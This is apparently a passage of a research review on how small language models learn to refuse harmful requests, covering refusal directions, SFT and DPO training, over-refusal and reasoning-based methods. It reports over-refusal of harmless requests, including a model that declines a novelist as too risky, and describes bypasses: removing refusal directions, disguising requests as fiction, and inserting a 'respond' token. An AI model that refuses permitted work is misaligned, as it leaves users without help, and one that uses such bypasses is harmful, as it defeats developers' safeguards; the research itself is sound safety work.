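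One of the researchers then tried Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public and consists mostly of ordinary text. It refused only 13% of harmful requests in a plain question-and-answer format. When the prompt began by describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Ordinary text seems to teach a model that assistants sometimes decline, while chatbot text or instruction data probably accounts for the fluent refusals of Qwen and Gemma. Three models and a quick check of a fourth are too few to establish how much each kind of data contributes.

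Post-training may change the refusal mechanism even when the base model already refuses. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a refusal direction taken from a base model generally fails to control refusal in its fine-tuned versions, although a direction from the finished model can control refusal in the base model. The changes seem to happen early in post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows an OLMo model through its published training stages and finds a working refusal direction by the end of SFT. That direction stayed almost the same through the later stages, but removing it had a larger effect after DPO than before.

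### Pruning models with and without safety training

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for the parameters that a model needs to write a harmful answer once something has bypassed its refusal. They reported that setting about 5 to 10 in every million parameters to zero greatly reduced harmful answers in three safety-trained models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most other abilities survived, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

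The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Damaging the parameters involved in refusal, by contrast, left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Recognizing harm, refusing and writing a harmful answer therefore depend on largely separate sets of parameters, at least in models of this size.

In pretrained models without safety training, Orgad and colleagues could not reduce harmful answers as sharply as in safety-trained models without also damaging general ability. The pretrained Qwen models were partial exceptions, and they already refused some requests, much as Kissane and colleagues had seen in Qwen 1.5.

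Mistral 7B Instruct is the most useful comparison because it was instruction-tuned but, according to Orgad and colleagues, had no explicit safety training. When they blocked its refusals, they found no separable set of parameters for harmful answers, so instruction tuning alone had not produced one. In OLMo 3 7B, the separation after pretraining and SFT depended almost entirely on refusal and collapsed when the researchers blocked it. From DPO onwards, some separation remained even with refusal blocked.

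This is evidence that safety training can do more than teach a model to open with an apology. It changes how the network produces harmful text, whereas a model without it appears to write a threatening letter with much the same parameters as any other letter. But the comparison cannot fully distinguish the effects of safety training from those of the extra training that usually accompanies it. The separation between the parameters used for harmful text and those used for other text also grew with model size, so it may be weak in a model with 1 billion parameters even after careful safety training.

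### Declining for lack of knowledge

A small model may decline a request because it is harmful or because the model lacks the information to answer it. Both kinds of reply can begin with "I'm sorry", so a test based only on the opening words may confuse them. The two could also share an internal mechanism.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines how Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer, with Qwen3 4B for comparison. The study used 784 factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. When a model lacked the knowledge to answer, it could decline or confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong answer. For example, Qwen3 1.7B named the wrong actor when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. It confabulated on 402 questions and declined only 147, all of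 them about events after its training data ended.

Kazei used a model's activation before the first word of its answer to partly predict whether it would decline. A probe of this activation was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from the question's wording and category for Qwen3 1.7B, and 16.3 points more accurate for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe had a clear advantage only on two other sets of questions. The activations therefore contained some sign that the model was about to decline, beyond what could be predicted from the question.

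Kazei then tried to cause refusals. In Qwen3 1.7B, Kazei found three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along any of them turned most confabulations into answers that opened like refusals. Only about a third of these continued as refusals, and the rest went back to answering the question. When Kazei supplied the opening words and left the activation alone, the same third became refusals. In this model, the directions seem to control little beyond the first few words of an answer. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of its refusals after a very strong push but only 30–40% after a weaker one.

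The audit by He and colleagues also scored only the start of each answer, which is a reason to be cautious about its results. Kazei tested harmless factual questions, though, so the refusals of harmful requests that He and colleagues studied may be more stable.

Kazei did not compare the two kinds of refusal directly, but *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions, each containing one unanswerable question, one harmful question, and two acceptable versions of these. For instance, a request for a fictional person's phone number calls for an admission of ignorance, while a request for a real private individual's number calls for a refusal on privacy grounds.

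The direction for declining unanswerable questions overlaps considerably with the direction for refusing harmful ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained to spot safety refusals also identified unanswerable questions 80–86% of the time, but one trained on unanswerable questions identified harmful ones only 58–63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to decline forms first and that later layers supply the reason.

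If small models work the same way, training one to admit ignorance might do little to make it refuse harmful requests. Finding a direction that makes a small model decline would also not establish that the model has a safety mechanism. Researchers would need to show that harmful requests activate that direction and that equally difficult harmless ones do not.

### The models that comply most

None of these studies intervened on TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA, MobiLlama or Dolly, which have some of the highest rates of compliance with harmful requests. Nobody appears to have published such a test on TinyLlama. The claim that these models comply because they lack an internal refusal mechanism is therefore untested.

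He and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They studied seven models, including the 360-million-parameter and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of SmolLM2, which both complied with about half of the direct requests in Wang and colleagues' test. But their refusal results cover only the five models that refused most, which may exclude both SmolLM2 models.

TinyLlama might be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, in which case refusal training would have to teach it that distinction first. This is less likely given that the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size, shows signs of recognizing harm, though Llama learned from about three times as much text and from larger models. TinyLlama might instead recognize harm but have no link from recognition to refusal. Or it might have a complete but weak refusal mechanism, like the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which refused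 more often when researchers strengthened the signal. In that case, a modest amount of refusal training might be enough.

Testing whether small models have a refusal mechanism would not take much work. After searching for candidate directions, He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 further trials per model to show that removing one direction stopped the model's refusals. For TinyLlama, adding a direction would be more informative than removing one, since the model has few refusals to remove.

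## Adding refusal by fine-tuning on examples and preferences

Developers can add refusal to a model by fine-tuning it, either on examples of refusals or on pairs of answers in which the refusal is marked as better. A few hundred examples can make a large difference. Keeping the model from also refusing harmless requests is harder.

### Training on examples of refusals

Supervised refusal training is ordinary SFT with some refusals in the data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, published an early open recipe for it, with four steps:

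1. **Collect harmful requests.** The researchers took 2,000 questions at random from a collection that Anthropic built by hiring people to provoke a model into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions, so "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide.
2. **Write safe answers.** GPT-3.5 wrote these too, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them.
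3. **Mix them with ordinary tasks.** The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 of the safety examples to 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset.
4. **Train on the answers.** The model reads each request, and training adjusts its parameters to make the written answer more likely.

Training in the fourth step works by reducing a number called the loss. If *p*₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the written answer, *p*₂ the probability of the second token after the first, and so on, then

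loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ).

Suppose the answer is "Sorry, I can't", split into three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is 4.7, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.67. The first token accounts for 3.9 of the original 4.7 because the model already gives the other tokens much higher probabilities once it has written "Sorry". This may be one reason why refusal training can teach a model little more than to apologize.

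Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000, or about 2–5% of the fine-tuning data, reduced harm substantially. Even with 2,000, its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within half a point of the original.

A model trained on 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions, such as one asking where to shoot a photo. Models whose safety examples phrased harmful requests only as questions complied more often when the same kind of request was phrased as an instruction, so developers need examples in all the forms that users type.

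Bianchi and colleagues tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and did not establish whether smaller ones need more examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to fine-tune three base models, with 1,000 safety examples each. A guard model rated 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to harmful prompts as safe, and 93% of Llama 3 8B's, but only 72% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's.

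The two Qwen models belong to the same family and were trained on the same examples, so comparing them gives better evidence of a size effect than comparing finished products. But the larger model was trained on four passes through the data and the smaller one on three, which may explain part of the gap. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Qwen's own 1.5B assistant almost never gave harmful answers to direct requests in Yi and colleagues' tests, although those tests used different prompts.

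*i tried to teach a math ai to say no*, a blog post by defygrad, shows that training a model to refuse in a narrow domain can take little data. A mathematics assistant with 1.5 billion parameters initially refused none of the harmful calculations in the test, such as working out a lethal dose. After SFT on 936 examples, 300 of them refusals, it refused all 11 plain requests and 12 of 17 disguised ones. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83% to 80%, and it wrongly refused about one in six legitimate questions that resembled harmful ones, such as a nurse's dosing calculation. The test had so few questions that the exact rates are unreliable.

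### Training on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a model only good answers to imitate, while preference training also gives it bad answers to avoid. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explains that when developers use preference training for safety, the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer to the same request.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning and tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters. For one pair of answers, the loss is

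loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*w* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*w* | *x*) ) − log( π(*l* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*l* | *x*) ) ] ).

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the request, *w* the preferred answer and *l* the rejected one.
- π(*w* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer after reading the request, and π(*l* | *x*) is the same for the rejected answer.
- π₀ is the same probability in the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began.
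- β is a positive number, set by the developer, that controls how closely the model stays to the reference.
- log is the natural logarithm, and σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Training reduces the average of this loss over all the pairs.

Suppose a user asks for a letter threatening a neighbour. The reference model gives the refusal a probability of 0.01 and the threatening letter 0.04. (Real probabilities of whole answers are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.) At the start, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and σ(0) is 0.5. The loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

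After some training, the refusal's probability is 0.08, eight times its starting value, and the letter's is 0.005, an eighth of its starting value. The logarithms of these two ratios are 2.08 and −2.08, a difference of 4.16. Multiplying the difference by a β of 0.1 gives 0.416. σ(0.416) is 0.603, so the loss has fallen to 0.507.

With β at 0.5, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.118. Moving further from the reference could then reduce the loss only slightly, so a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. DPO also adjusts the parameters most for pairs where the model, compared with the reference, still favors the rejected response.

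DPO can make harmful answers rarer without making refusals more common. Suppose the refusal's probability had instead halved, from 0.01 to 0.005, while the letter's had fallen to 1/128 of its original value. The difference between the logarithms would again be 4.16 and the loss 0.507. The probability lost by the refusal and the letter would have gone to other answers, which could be anything from a differently worded refusal to a garbled sentence.

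There is good reason to teach refusals by SFT before DPO. In early tests for *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that DPO produced the refusal behaviour they wanted only after an SFT stage. DPO also needs preference pairs that favour refusal, because general-purpose pairs can weaken refusal, as may have happened with MiniCPM 2B.

Even preference pairs written to teach refusal may not be enough when the harm is hard to see. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO on 4,410 pairs to teach models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B, to refuse harmful requests that looked harmless and involved software tools. By the study's strict measure, no model refused more than 25% of these requests before DPO. Most models improved, but even the best after training, Llama 3.1 8B, failed to refuse two-thirds of them. Average refusal rates were about three to four times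 as high by more lenient measures. The study provides little evidence about plainly harmful requests, which are easier to recognize.

Writing preference pairs by hand is expensive, so Saha, Halder and colleagues automated the work for small models in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026). Their system generates harmful prompts aimed at a particular model's weaknesses, collects the model's answers and has other models judge them for safety and helpfulness. It then trains the model on the resulting pairs and repeats the cycle. The researchers report a 12.41% improvement in safety with no loss of helpfulness, using as little as one-eleventh of the data that methods based on human labels needed.

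### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

A harmful request consists mostly of harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal training links all its words to refusal, including the harmless ones. They call the harmless part of such a request a refusal trigger. For example, one training request was for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. Its trigger is a request about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely".

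To test the idea, the researchers took a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and trained it to refuse again. The model declined 4% of the triggers before training and 71% afterwards, with harmful examples given a fifth of the weight in training. GPT-4o then reworded the triggers in three steps, each less like the original request, and the model declined 71%, 64% and 45% of them respectively. By the last step, the filing cabinet request no longer mentioned the cabinet and was only about safely obtaining documents from an office.

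Lu, Xu and colleagues explain the same effect mathematically. When a model trains on refusing a harmful request *x*, the probability that it refuses another request *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to *K*(*x*′, *x*), a measure of how similarly the two requests affect the model's parameters. They estimated *K* for small samples of prompts and found that it was high between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. It stayed high throughout SFT, so training the model harder to refuse the harmful requests made it refuse more of the look-alikes too.

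The way refusals are written in the training data also affects which harmless requests a model declines. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasons for declining and added a stock refusal sentence only when the request contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's rate of answering harmless questions about shooting, such as those about photography, fell from 88% to 72%. Its rates for harmless questions containing "kill", "drug" and "steal" hardly changed, because the model had associated the stock sentence only with "shoot".

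### Adding harmless look-alikes

If harmless wording becomes a trigger for refusal, developers can add training examples in which the same wording gets a helpful answer. Xue and colleagues turned the triggers from their harmful requests into 248 harmless examples and compared these with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. Llama 3 refused 96% of mathematics problems when trained with the Alpaca examples, but only 1% with the 248 matched examples. The average rate of harmful compliance on three test sets rose from 0.5% to 4.4%, still far below the 83% before refusal training.

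The improvement is probably larger than most developers should expect, because a model that refuses nearly every mathematics problem is an unusually poor starting point. Bianchi and colleagues had also used Alpaca and had no such problem. Xue and colleagues write that their method reduces refusals to below their level before training, but their results contradict this. For example, the refusal rate on one set of difficult harmless prompts rose from 17% before training to 59% after it.

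Jain and colleagues found a similar benefit with less extreme models. After they trained Llama 3 8B on about 10,000 refusals of several kinds, it declined 32% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Adding only about 1,000 such requests with helpful answers reduced this to 18%. Excessive refusal also occurred outside safety. When they taught a model to decline questions about events after its training data ended, it also began to decline about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented this.

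Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones does not always help a small model. When Lu, Xu and colleagues added harmless XSTest prompts to the SFT data for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model answered only 75% of those same prompts, up from 73%. The trigger account may explain the small gain, because people wrote the XSTest prompts independently of the harmful requests in the training data, so the wording of the two may not have matched.

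### Separating the two kinds of request first

Lu, Xu and colleagues had more success by adding a short stage, which they call contrastive refinement, before ordinary refusal training. They gave the model 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resembled them, and compared the resulting activations at a middle layer. Training pulled together activations from the same group and pushed apart those from different groups, with the strongest push on pairs that were hardest for the model to separate. The layers after that layer stayed fixed during this stage.

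The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. SCANS is an earlier method that adjusts a model's activations while it runs.

| Method | Safe answers to harmful prompts | XSTest answered | CoCoNot answered | OR-Bench answered | OKTest answered | PHTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone | 72% | 73% | 88% | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Look-alikes added to SFT | 77% | 75% | 90% | 69% | 76% | 75% |
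| SCANS | 65% | 83% | 92% | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Contrastive refinement | 81% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 86% | 86% |

The five sets after the first column contain harmless prompts, so a higher figure means less over-refusal. The 98% on XSTest is the least informative because the extra stage used the same prompts. The gains of 10 or 11 points on the other four sets are better evidence that the model learned a general distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. SCANS did slightly better on two of those four sets, but it made the model less safe.

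Safety improved only in the 1.5B model, from 72% to 81%, and fell by one or two points in the two larger models. Perhaps the small model had more trouble telling the two groups apart, and learning to separate them also helped it refuse. If so, the method may suit a model such as TinyLlama, whose ability to recognize harm is uncertain. However, Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost up to three points on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

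### Giving reasons without a refusal sentence

Most refusals in training data open with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim removed the opening and trained models on the reason alone. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained this way replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, without giving instructions or apologizing. It still declined the request, although phrase matching might count the answer as compliance.

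Researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the method also worked in two smaller models.

| Model | Safety answers in training | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Stock sentence only | 4% | 1% | 40% |
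| Gemma 2 2B | Stock sentence and reason | 2% | 5% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Reason only | 3% | 10% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Stock sentence only | 2% | 0% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Stock sentence and reason | 2% | 2% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Reason only | 1% | 7% | 72% |

Removing the stock sentence raised the share of harmless questions answered by 19 and 25 percentage points in the two models. Each model also complied with five more of the 100 harmful questions in MaliciousInstruct. Either of these increases in harmful compliance could be due to chance, but the Llama and Mistral models in the main tests showed similar increases, so the method probably makes models slightly less safe.

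Even the best of these models gave less than a full answer to more than a quarter of the harmless questions. One likely reason is that safety examples made up 20% of the training data, several times the share that Bianchi and colleagues found sufficient.

A friendly opening, "Thank you for asking!", caused nearly as much over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B as the apology did, so the fixed opening seems to be part of the problem. When the reasons named the specific danger, such as counterfeiting money, instead of "this kind of behavior", the model answered 80% of the harmless XSTest questions rather than 66%.

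Kim and Kim describe the effect on other abilities as negligible. However, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 69% on school mathematics after training on reasons alone and 76% after training on the full refusals. Gemma 2 9B did better with reasons alone, scoring 65% compared with 59%, so developers should test each model.

### Letting the operator set the refusal rate

Jain and colleagues made a model's caution adjustable after training, whereas the methods above fix it during training. During SFT, they placed a special "refuse" token before every refusal and a "respond" token before every other answer. The trained model predicts one of these tokens before it writes anything else. The operator chooses a threshold between 0 and 1, and the model starts with the "refuse" token whenever that token's probability exceeds the threshold, so a lower threshold produces more refusals.

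In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the model explains that H.G. Wells wrote it, but with a high one it makes up a date.

Even at the default setting, the tokens reduced refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 18% to 13% in a model that had also trained on such requests. However, 29 of the 1,048 responses that began with "refuse" still answered the request, often after a disclaimer.

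Separate tokens for different kinds of refusal allow finer control than a single general token. When Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold for two of five kinds, the model refused 5 and 8 percentage points more of those requests, and its refusals of similar but harmless requests hardly changed. Lowering the threshold on a single general token raised the rate of those unnecessary refusals from 13% to 23%.

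A company could use this method to make one small model stricter in a children's app than in a tool for pharmacists, without training it twice. The method offers little protection once people can download the model. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker could insert the "respond" token, and they expect companies to block access to it, but someone who runs the model on a laptop can insert the token or set the threshold to 1. The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well a 1B model's token probabilities would separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

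### How the training method changes the mechanism

Two models can refuse at similar rates through different internal mechanisms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with three methods and examined the resulting mechanisms. The methods were SFT on refusals; SFT on refusals preceded by written reasoning about whether the request was safe; and ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no reference model.

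The table gives rates of harmful answers to 420 StrongREJECT prompts, most of them disguised, and of refusals on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

| Training | Harmful: Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful: Gemma 2 9B | Harmful: Qwen3 8B | Over-refusal: Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal: Gemma 2 9B | Over-refusal: Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 72.1% | 33.3% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
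| SFT | 34.3% | 31.0% | 7.4% | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 7.9% | 4.3% | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT did worst on both measures in all three models. The comparison with ORPO is not entirely fair, because ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the researchers had to build a different training set for it. They also counted over-refusal by phrase matching, which may miss some refusals from models that reason first.

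The models' refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but it strengthened gradually through the network after reasoning training.

The parts responsible for refusal changed too. In Llama after SFT, one attention head, a component that carries information between words, had a strong effect against refusing. After reasoning training, the largest effect came from a block of neurons near the end of the network and favoured refusal. In Qwen, blocks of neurons had the largest effect regardless of the training method.

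These differences affect whether developers can correct a model later. Adding a refusal direction to the Llama models quickly destroyed their ability to answer general-knowledge questions, while Gemma's accuracy stayed stable. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tried met all three goals: spreading refusal across many components, making the model safe without reducing its other abilities, and letting developers correct its behavior with small edits.

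All three models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the layers and heads identified in them will not apply to a 1B model, since they differ even among these three. The finding that the training method shapes the mechanism is more likely to hold, because it appeared in three separate model families. The advantage of reasoning is the least certain to hold, because small models reason less well and may need a larger model to teach them.

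### Refusal training below 1 billion parameters

Controlled studies of refusal training are scarce below 1 billion parameters. The closest is *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), which compares SFT alone, DPO alone and SFT followed by DPO on OPT-350M. It tests only one model, and its training data come from Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Bianchi and colleagues had decided against using that collection because its replies to malicious questions are often generic and do not properly refuse.

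Qwen 2.5 0.5B's low rate of compliance with harmful requests suggests that refusal is possible at this size. Nobody appears to have measured how many refusal examples a model with 135 or 360 million parameters needs, or how many harmless requests it would then decline. The 1.5B results suggest that such a model would need more than 1,000 examples and would have more trouble telling harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. Fine-tuning all three sizes of SmolLM2 on the same data could test this.

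## Teaching small models to reason about whether to refuse

Refusal training works best on requests that resemble the training examples, so it works less well on disguised ones. For example, someone who wants a letter that will frighten a minority group can ask for it as research for a novel. The request then looks much like a harmless one about fiction, and a model that has only learned to refuse certain wording may write the letter.

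A small model trained on direct refusals can still comply with many disguised harmful requests. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct further on direct refusals. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 4.8% to 1.6% on the plain questions in StrongREJECT, and from 42.8% to 23.3% on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 disguised requests.

Written reasoning might help because a language model produces each token from all the text before it, including its own output. If the model first writes that the user wants an intimidating letter, and that the novel does not change what the letter would contain, its answer will be based partly on that plain description of the request. Such reasoning helped the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models that Nguyen and colleagues trained. However, smaller models reason less well, and reasoning about every request slows down a phone.

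### Reasoning only about suspicious requests

EASE trains a small model in two phases. In the first, a larger model teaches it to reason about safety. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 plainly harmful requests from a public collection and had GPT-4o sort them into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, received each request with the safety policy for its category, then wrote its reasoning and an answer. Llama Guard 3 screened out harmful answers. The small model trained on the requests, reasoning and answers without seeing the policies, so it had to learn to apply them from memory.

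After the first phase, the model reasons about nearly everything, so the second phase teaches it when to refuse or answer immediately. The researchers gave the original small model 10,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak's training set and selected 1,500 that it had answered harmfully. The teacher wrote reasoning for these 1,500. They then added 1,000 plainly harmful requests with immediate refusals and 1,750 ordinary tasks with immediate answers, and trained the small model on the mixture once.

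The table compares EASE with plain refusal training and with deliberative alignment, an earlier method that makes a model reason about every request. General ability is the average score on three tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The last column gives the average answer length on HellaSwag, the common-sense test.

| Model and further training | Harmful, StrongREJECT (plain) | Harmful, WildJailbreak (disguised) | Harmful, WildChat (real users' requests) | General ability | Tokens per HellaSwag answer |
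|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, none | 4.8% | 42.8% | 32.2% | 60.7% | 29 |
| Refusal training | 1.6% | 23.3% | 17.3% | 59.6% | 30 |
| Deliberative alignment | 1.0% | 11.7% | 12.2% | 59.8% | 317 |
| EASE | 1.0% | 6.9% | 11.9% | 60.5% | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, none | 2.2% | 46.7% | 29.2% | 70.3% | 37 |
| Refusal training | 1.6% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 68.1% | 27 |
| Deliberative alignment | 0.3% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 69.4% | 331 |
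| EASE | 0.3% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 70.0% | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, none | 4.8% | 32.5% | 40.3% | 65.1% | 27 |
| Refusal training | 0.7% | 12.7% | 26.1% | 62.1% | 29 |
| Deliberative alignment | 0.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% | 64.3% | 340 |
| EASE | 0.3% | 3.4% | 8.4% | 64.4% | 33 |

On ordinary tasks, EASE models write much less than models trained with deliberative alignment. On a HellaSwag question about how to finish a sentence about children bringing dessert to their family, the 3B Qwen model trained with deliberative alignment wrote several paragraphs, including a reminder to avoid discriminatory language, before choosing "enjoys eating the dessert together". The EASE version gave only the answer. EASE models reasoned about 78–81% of WildJailbreak requests, at most 4.5% of StrongREJECT questions and none of the general tasks. Their answers are still long when they do reason. On WildJailbreak, the EASE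 version of Llama wrote 333 tokens per answer, compared with 61 after refusal training.

EASE's advantage on WildJailbreak is partly due to its second phase, which used 1,500 requests from the same collection. Deliberative alignment is a better test of reasoning itself. It roughly halved the rate left by refusal training in the 1.5B model, but hardly changed it in Llama. EASE also reduced harmful answers from 12–44% to 0–6% when three attack methods were applied to 50 AdvBench requests. This suggests that the training carries over to other disguises, though each figure is based on only 50 prompts.

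The smaller loss of general ability may come from the 1,750 ordinary tasks, which the refusal training seems to have lacked. None of these tests measures over-refusal, which is a more serious gap. When Shi and colleagues gave the 3B Qwen model the request for a frightening letter, it wrote in its reasoning that the novelist might be genuine but that the policy was too strict to take the risk. A model that reasons this way may also refuse real novelists.

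The choice of teacher also mattered. The 1.5B student learned better from reasoning models than from ordinary chat models, and better from smaller reasoning models than from larger ones. The researchers suggest that a small student cannot learn reasoning far beyond its own ability. However, a 7B teacher was too weak. It sometimes gave harmful answers, and its student did worse even after the researchers filtered these out.

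### Asking a model to criticize its own answer

A model can also reason about harm after it has written an answer. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, has a model criticize and revise its answers according to written principles, then trains it on the revisions. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested the criticism and revision steps without the training.

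The experiment used "uncensored" versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Third-party developers had removed the refusal direction from these versions. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts from HarmBench, 15 in each of six categories. It was then told to check its answer for anything harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, and in a second instruction to rewrite the answer, refusing politely if the request itself was harmful.

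Harmful answers fell by more than half in most of the models. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B improved most and eliminated harmful content in some categories. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also improved, although Gemma did less well on requests about illegal activities. Qwen 2.5 7B improved only slightly. It often failed to identify its own answer as harmful, and some of its revisions were worse than the originals.

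Chacón Menke and Phan conclude that self-criticism depends on a model's ability to detect harm. The failures fit this explanation, but they do not show that Qwen 2.5 is naturally worse at detecting harm. The four uncensored versions came from four different publishers, and removing refusal may have damaged the Qwen version more than the others. Detecting harm was also not always enough. Some models added a warning but left the harmful content in place, and many justified helping with cybercrime as educational.

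DeepSeek's model often questioned the user's intent in its reasoning before it refused, and usually did not when it complied. The questioning may cause refusals, or the two may only tend to occur together. The method needs no training data, but each request takes three rounds of writing, and the study did not test whether the models would revise harmless answers into refusals.

### Models that write their own refusals

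Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, do without a larger teacher. Their starting point is that a model may comply with a harmful request even though it could recognize the harm and refuse. ThinkSafe brings out this ability in four steps:

1. The researchers put an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
2. The model writes its reasoning and a refusal. It also answers harmless prompts, without the instruction.
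3. Llama Guard 3 discards unsafe answers.
4. The model trains on what remains, with the instruction deleted, so that it learns to refuse without being told.

A teacher's refusals may be safe but written in a way that the student would rarely choose, and learning them changes the student more than necessary. Lee and colleagues express this with KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

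KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log *a* + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺).

Here *p* is the original model's distribution of answers to a prompt, and *a* is the share of those answers that the filter accepts. The distribution *p*⁺ is *p* with the rejected answers removed, and *r* is the distribution of accepted answers used for training. The last term is zero only when *r* equals *p*⁺, so the smallest change that makes the model safe keeps its own safe answers in their original proportions.

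Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a curt refusal 4% of the time, a reasoned refusal 16% of the time and harmful help otherwise. The filter accepts only the refusals, so a fifth of the accepted answers are curt and four-fifths are reasoned. Training on that mixture moves the model a distance of −log 0.2, or 1.61. Training on refusals from a teacher that writes four curt ones for every reasoned one would move it 2.44. ThinkSafe's instruction also alters the mixture, so the method is better than a teacher by this measure only if it alters the mixture less than the teacher does.

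The table compares ThinkSafe with a method that trains on refusals preceded by one fixed line of thought. Harmful compliance is the average over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the over-refusal figures come from XSTest.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, fixed refusals | Harmful, ThinkSafe | Over-refusal, fixed refusals | Over-refusal, ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.6% | 30.7% | 37.4% | 83.6% | 6.4% |
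| Qwen3 1.7B | 46.6% | 26.7% | 22.5% | 61.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.8% | 24.2% | 5.8% | 32.0% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 67.0% | 66.4% | 55.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 57.9% | 45.4% | 39.2% | 43.6% | 0.4% |

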